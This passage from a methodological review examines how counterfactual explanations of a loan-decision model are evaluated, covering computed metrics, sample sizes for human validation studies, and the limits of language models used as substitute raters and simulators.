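Röber and colleagues describe the first result as better understanding of the model, but the interval group may just have stayed closer to the AI's price, which people could see as they answered. People who later chose to rely on the AI tended to make smaller errors than those who relied on themselves, and the interval group was more willing than the group without explanations to let the AI decide later. The second task is a better test of understanding, and the explanations made no detectable difference there.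 This doesn't contradict VanNostrand's result, because participants in that study had the explanation in front of them.

In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues compared three groups of people, 64 in total, who saw counterfactuals generated by a program. One group could reweight or exclude features. For the other two, the program either varied these settings at random or kept them fixed. Changing the weights changes which counterfactuals count as close, so the study also roughly tests whether the choice of distance matters. All three groups understood the model about equally well, although people with fixed settings thought they understood it best. But with about 21 people per group, the study would probably have missed any difference smaller than about 0.9 standard deviations.

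Comparing two methods can show which one helps people more, but it can't validate a metric. Suffian and colleagues found that people performed better with UFCE than with DiCE. If the two methods don't tie, even a metric unrelated to understanding has a 50% chance of ranking UFCE higher. Among seven such metrics, we would expect three or four to appear to agree with people. Validating a metric by comparing methods would take perhaps ten or more methods, all tested on people with the same task.

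### Which metrics to report

Computed metrics are still the best way to establish facts about an explanation. The problem arises when researchers use them to support claims about readers:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The counterfactual changes the decision | Run the model on it |
| It changes little | Number of features changed, and distance with the scale stated |
| No much smaller change would do | Excess distance over the closest valid counterfactual |
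| It resembles real approved applicants | Distance to the nearest approved applicants |
| Applicants find it realistic or satisfying | Ratings from people like the applicants |
| Applicants would choose to act on it | Choices, and preferably what they do afterwards |
| It helps applicants understand the model | A comprehension test on new cases |

A paper that proposes a new method should report at least the first four, along with the method's failure rate. Counterfactual A, for example, is valid with a probability of 0.52, changes one feature, and lies at a range-scaled L1 distance of 0.40, which is 0.15 more than necessary. Readers can check each number and decide how much it matters.

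Averaging the metrics into one quality score would hide this information. The score would depend on the relative weights of sparsity and completeness, and the rating studies provide no weights that work across domains.

Some metrics can filter out bad explanations even if they don't correlate with people's ratings of good ones. An invalid counterfactual misinforms the applicant even if she likes it, and one that requires a credit score of 1,000 is useless as advice. Rejecting such explanations before an experiment also saves participants' time.

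### Designing a convincing validation

The first requirement is enough explanations. Suppose a metric has a true correlation of 0.3 with people's judgments, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting it within one dataset:

| Design | Explanations needed |
|---|---|
| One metric, perfectly reliable ratings | 85 |
| Seven metrics with a correction for seven tests, perfectly reliable ratings | 133 |
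| Seven metrics with the correction, ratings with a reliability of 0.6 | 226 |

The last design needs 452 people for each dataset, with 24 raters per explanation and 12 explanations per person. That is expensive, but a team could reduce the cost by choosing one or two metrics in advance instead of testing seven.

The explanations should come from several methods, so that their scores cover the range expected in use. Before collecting data, the researchers should write down the main outcome, the expected direction of each correlation and which end of every scale is good. They should then test the relationship on a different dataset from the one in which they found it. The main outcome should match the claim, so a metric of understanding should be checked against a comprehension test, even if ratings are easier to collect.

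A correlation found this way would justify using the metric to compare explanations of the same kind. To justify generating explanations that score better on it, researchers also need an experiment that changes one property and keeps the others as constant as possible. For example, a fourth counterfactual, D, could have an income of 50, a debt of 15 and the same credit score of 640. D is as far from the original input as A (an L1 distance of 0.40) and has a similar probability of approval (0.57 against 0.52), but it changes two features instead of one. Researchers could show A to one group and D to another, then ask both groups to predict the lender's decisions on the same new applicants. Repeating this with many such pairs, and with more than one model, would show whether making fewer changes helps people understand a model or only improves the sparsity score.

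## Language models as substitutes for human participants

Validating seven metrics could take 452 people per dataset, and few teams can afford to recruit that many. Some have therefore tried replacing participants with language models, which can read thousands of explanations in a day. A language model can act as a rater, predicting how people would rate an explanation. It can also act as a simulator, reading an explanation and predicting the explained model's decisions, as a person would in a comprehension test.

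To judge a language model that rates explanations, researchers can directly compare its ratings with people's. A language model that simulates participants is harder to judge. It is usually scored on the share of the explained model's decisions that it predicts correctly, but it could get them all right without showing what people would learn from the explanations.

### Predicting CounterEval's ratings

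Domnich and colleagues collected the CounterEval ratings partly to train language models to imitate them. They averaged people's answers for each quality in each scenario, which gave 240 ratings, and sorted these into low, medium and high. They then trained language models on 192 of the ratings and tested whether the models could name the right category for the other 48.

They chose the 48 held-out ratings in two ways. In the first, they held out six ratings of each quality, so a model might have to predict a scenario's feasibility after training on its trust and satisfaction ratings. Those ratings partly reveal the answer, because people's ratings of the same scenario tend to rise and fall together. In the second, they held out all the ratings of six scenarios, which is a fairer test.

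| Language model | Accuracy, single ratings held out | Accuracy, whole scenarios held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, untrained | 63% | 58% |
| Llama 3 70B, untrained | 57% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 85% | 74% |
| Llama 3 70B, trained | 85% | 81% |

The 81% is the best guide to performance on new explanations, but it comes from only 48 ratings. If the ratings were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 68% to 90%. But they come from six scenarios, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

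Domnich and colleagues compare these results with the 33% expected from random guessing, which is too low a baseline. Hardly any scenario scored low on understandability, and complexity ratings clustered around the middle. Judging by the published averages and spreads, always guessing the most common category for each quality would be right about 60–70% of the time over the whole dataset. The untrained models did no better. The test ratings may have been more evenly spread, since the team picked the six scenarios to include good and bad examples, but training still helped much less than a rise from 33% to 81% would suggest.

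Results for single qualities are even less certain because each had only six test ratings. On the unseen scenarios, the trained Llama 3 70B was right about 88% of satisfaction ratings, 67% of feasibility ratings and 50% of trust ratings. Feasibility and trust were the best predictors of people's satisfaction, so a model that often misjudges them would not reliably show why people dislike an explanation. However, this model never mistook a low rating for a high one or the reverse, so it could be useful for finding very bad explanations.

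The team also trained the model to imitate four individual participants. It matched three of them about 90% of the time and the fourth only 66% of the time.

### XAI-Arena

In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4, a newer model than GPT-4 and Llama 3, to rate five kinds of explanation, including DiCE counterfactuals and SHAP feature-importance scores. They prompted it to answer as a machine-learning developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user, and to rate eight qualities from 1 to 7, which produced 17,252 sets of ratings. Among the text-only explanations, DiCE's counterfactuals scored highest for clarity and "actionability" and lowest for transparency.

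"Actionability" here means how much the explanation would help someone using the prediction to make a decision, which is different from feasibility. In the loan case, that person could be the loan officer rather than the applicant.

To compare GPT-5.4's ratings with people's, the researchers asked 48 participants to rate six explanations of a model's prediction about whether one customer would leave a telecoms company. The main comparison used the four text-only explanations, two from DiCE and two from SHAP. Rating each on eight qualities gave 32 pairs of average ratings. The rank correlation between people's average ratings and GPT-5.4's was 0.69.

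This correlation mixes two kinds of agreement. People and GPT-5.4 may agree that explanations in general are clearer than they are actionable, without agreeing on which explanation is better. Suppose they rated two of the loan explanations like this:

| | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| A, clarity | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| B, clarity | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| A, actionability | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| B, actionability | 3.0 | 2.5 |

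The rank correlation is 0.60, but the language model rates the wrong explanation higher on both qualities, so choosing between A and B at random would work better than relying on its ratings.

The results for single qualities suggest that this could be a problem. The correlation was 1.00 for simplicity and transparency, 0.39 for clarity and −0.89 for actionability. Each figure is based on only four explanations, so none is reliable, and Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues call these patterns exploratory. But the human data don't support the finding that counterfactuals are the most actionable explanations, and if anything count against it. GPT-5.4's ratings also differed from people's by 0.87 points on average, more than twice DiCE's 0.40-point lead over SHAP on actionability.

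The comparison with people also averaged over all four roles, so it can't show whether real developers or end users would give the ratings that the models gave in those roles. The role made a large difference to the ratings. For example, GPT-5.4 rated explanations 1.84 points simpler as a developer than as an end user.

The ratings also depend on which language model is used. When the researchers gave the same prompts to two other models, Claude Opus 4.7's simplicity ratings correlated with GPT-5.4's at 0.80, but those of Mistral Small 4, an open-weight model, correlated at only 0.09.

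Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues recommend using language models to screen explanations before a human study, and say they don't intend XAI-Arena to replace one.

### Predicting twice, without and with the explanation

Tests of simulators usually have two phases. Suppose a language model has to predict whether the lender would approve a new applicant. In the first phase, it sees the original applicant's file, the refusal and the new application. In the second, it also sees counterfactual A. The explanation's score is the difference:

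gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The first phase serves as the control group, since a language model already knows a lot about loans.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran this test with both people and language models. GPT-4 answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and explained its answers. Then 28 volunteers, mostly regular users of language models, predicted its answers to related questions. With the explanations, their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The phase with explanations always came second, so practice may have contributed to both increases.

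The simulators appeared to benefit far more than people did. Across all the conditions Hong and Roth tested, including explanations from two other models, GPT-3.5 Turbo gained about 31 percentage points on average and GPT-4.1 about 15. But the simulators could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people had to choose yes or no. "Don't know" buttons cause the same problem. In one condition, GPT-4.1 answered 77% of the questions without explanations and 92% with them. Its accuracy over all questions rose from 66% to 81%, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 86% to 88%. If it had guessed at random whenever it declined, the gain would have been about 7 points instead of 15.

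The simulators also predicted people's answers poorly. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same answer as people 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them, and the results by question type imply about 57% for GPT-4.1 in both phases. Random guessing would match people's answers 50% of the time. A researcher who used only these simulators would have concluded that the explanations helped a great deal, but they barely helped the volunteers.

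### High scores without an explanation

This mismatch may arise partly because simulators can often predict a model's answer by solving the problem themselves. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, tested this on models that classify texts, for example by the writer's profession or emotion. They balanced the test so that the explained model was wrong in half the cases. A simulator that always gave the true answer would score 50%.

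On several datasets, simulators scored over 70% when given only the task and the class names. They had no explanations or examples of the explained model's decisions, so they must have made many of the same mistakes as that model. Adding explanations usually changed their predictions little. In one comparison, an explanation linked "dentist" to words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another listed "professor" and "faculty" as evidence against it. The methods that produced these two explanations got the same average score on the group of professions that included dentists.

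Hiding the class names stops simulators from solving the task directly but creates another shortcut. If the test calls the lender's decisions "Class 0" and "Class 1", an explanation that only reveals that Class 1 means approval would greatly help a simulator without describing how this lender decides. Poché and colleagues tested an explanation of this kind, and it scored higher than every real method of the same type.

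Explanations helped on average with three of the four simulators, most clearly when the emotions were hard to tell apart, so these results don't prove that simulators ignore explanations. The simulators were also fairly small (up to 15 billion parameters) and answered without first reasoning step by step, so larger models may use explanations better. But a high score isn't evidence of a good explanation if the simulator scores nearly as high without it.

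Even a large gain in prediction accuracy may have little to do with the model being explained. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had GPT-5 mini predict how three models would answer questions about a passage. When GPT-5 mini read a model's step-by-step reasoning about one question, its exact matches on another question rose by 18 to 24 points, compared with only 3 to 4 points when it read justifications written after the answer. Hong and Roth then used one model's reasoning to predict the other two models' answers. Llama 3's reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points in predicting its own answers and by an average of 18.2 points in predicting the others'. About three-quarters of that gain therefore seems to come from information about the passage that would help predict any competent model's answers.

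### Helping one simulator and misleading another

An explanation can help one simulator and harm another. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, studied odd behaviour in language models by editing prompts and running the models again, which let them check any claim about what would change a model's behaviour. For example, Gemma 3 misdescribed the output of a short program in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

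They also trained models to explain their own behaviour and tested whether the explanations helped simulators predict the effects of such edits. The explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, because the explanations often contained confident, specific claims that were wrong. Strong simulators were probably hurt more because they already predict well from the conversation alone, so relying on a false claim can reduce their accuracy more.

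A researcher using a weak simulator would thus conclude that the training had worked, while one using a strong simulator would conclude that it had done harm. Nobody knows which simulator people resemble more, and the answer may differ between a first-time borrower and an experienced loan officer.

Karvonen and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools for reading a model's internal activity. None of the tools improved Claude's predictions over those it made from the conversation alone, and results were similar for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tools changed some predictions, but made them worse about as often as they made them better.

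### What carries over to counterfactual explanations

CounterEval and XAI-Arena include counterfactual explanations, but the simulation studies above don't. Those studies mostly test what language models write about their own answers, along with lists of important words or concepts. We can therefore infer little about A, B or C from the size of the gains in those studies. A model's reasoning about a passage can contain the answer to the next question, whereas a counterfactual explanation such as "with an income of $60,000 the loan would have been approved" contains one fact about one applicant.

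The methodological problems of studies with human participants also arise with language models. A language model can predict many loan decisions from general knowledge, and its score will depend on whether it may decline to guess. The remedy used in the comprehension studies, including cases where the lender's model does something unexpected, also works here.

Counterfactual explanations raise a further problem because language models don't share the memory limits that make sparsity matter for people. A language model can consult the whole explanation whenever it makes a prediction, so it might do as well with 23 changes as with two. It may also work out a formula from several counterfactuals, which few applicants would try to do. Results from simulators could therefore fail to reflect the difficulties that sparsity is supposed to reduce. None of these studies tested this possibility.

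The most relevant evidence is a study, mentioned by Domnich and colleagues, in which another team replaced the human participants in an earlier experiment with seven language models. The experiment compared counterfactual and causal explanations, and the models reproduced some of the original conclusions. That is encouraging, but a researcher without human results for comparison wouldn't know which of the models' conclusions to believe.

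### What to check before using a substitute

Before a language model replaces human participants, its answers should agree with theirs on explanations it was not trained on. The test should hold out whole scenarios, and preferably whole subjects, so that a rater trained on diabetes and income is tested on loans. For each quality, the rater should be more accurate than always giving the most common answer. A simulator's answers should be compared with people's answers, including their mistakes, as well as with the explained model's decisions.

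A simulator's scores should also differ between methods in the same way as people's scores. If people score 70% after reading explanations from one method and 62% after another, a simulator that scores 90% and 82% would still be useful for choosing between them. A simulator that scores 70% on both would be closer to people's scores but wouldn't show which method is better. As with computed metrics, checking this takes human results for several methods, not just two.

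Finally, a simulator's advantage should disappear when the researcher removes or scrambles the explanation. For example, the researcher could tell it that the refused applicant would have needed an income of $90,000, then ask about the same applicant with an income of $70,000. The lender would approve her, but a simulator that relied on the false explanation would predict a refusal. A simulator that still predicts approval is using information other than the explanation. Swapping in an explanation from another lender would show how much of the advantage comes from general information about loans. Models used as raters need a similar check, and their feasibility ratings should fall sharply when an explanation includes an impossible credit score of 1,000. Some people should also be given the same altered explanations, because they may not notice every change either.

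These checks require human participants, so a substitute saves money only if researchers then use it on many more explanations of the same kind. They would also have to repeat the checks whenever they switched models, since even a more capable model may respond to explanations differently.
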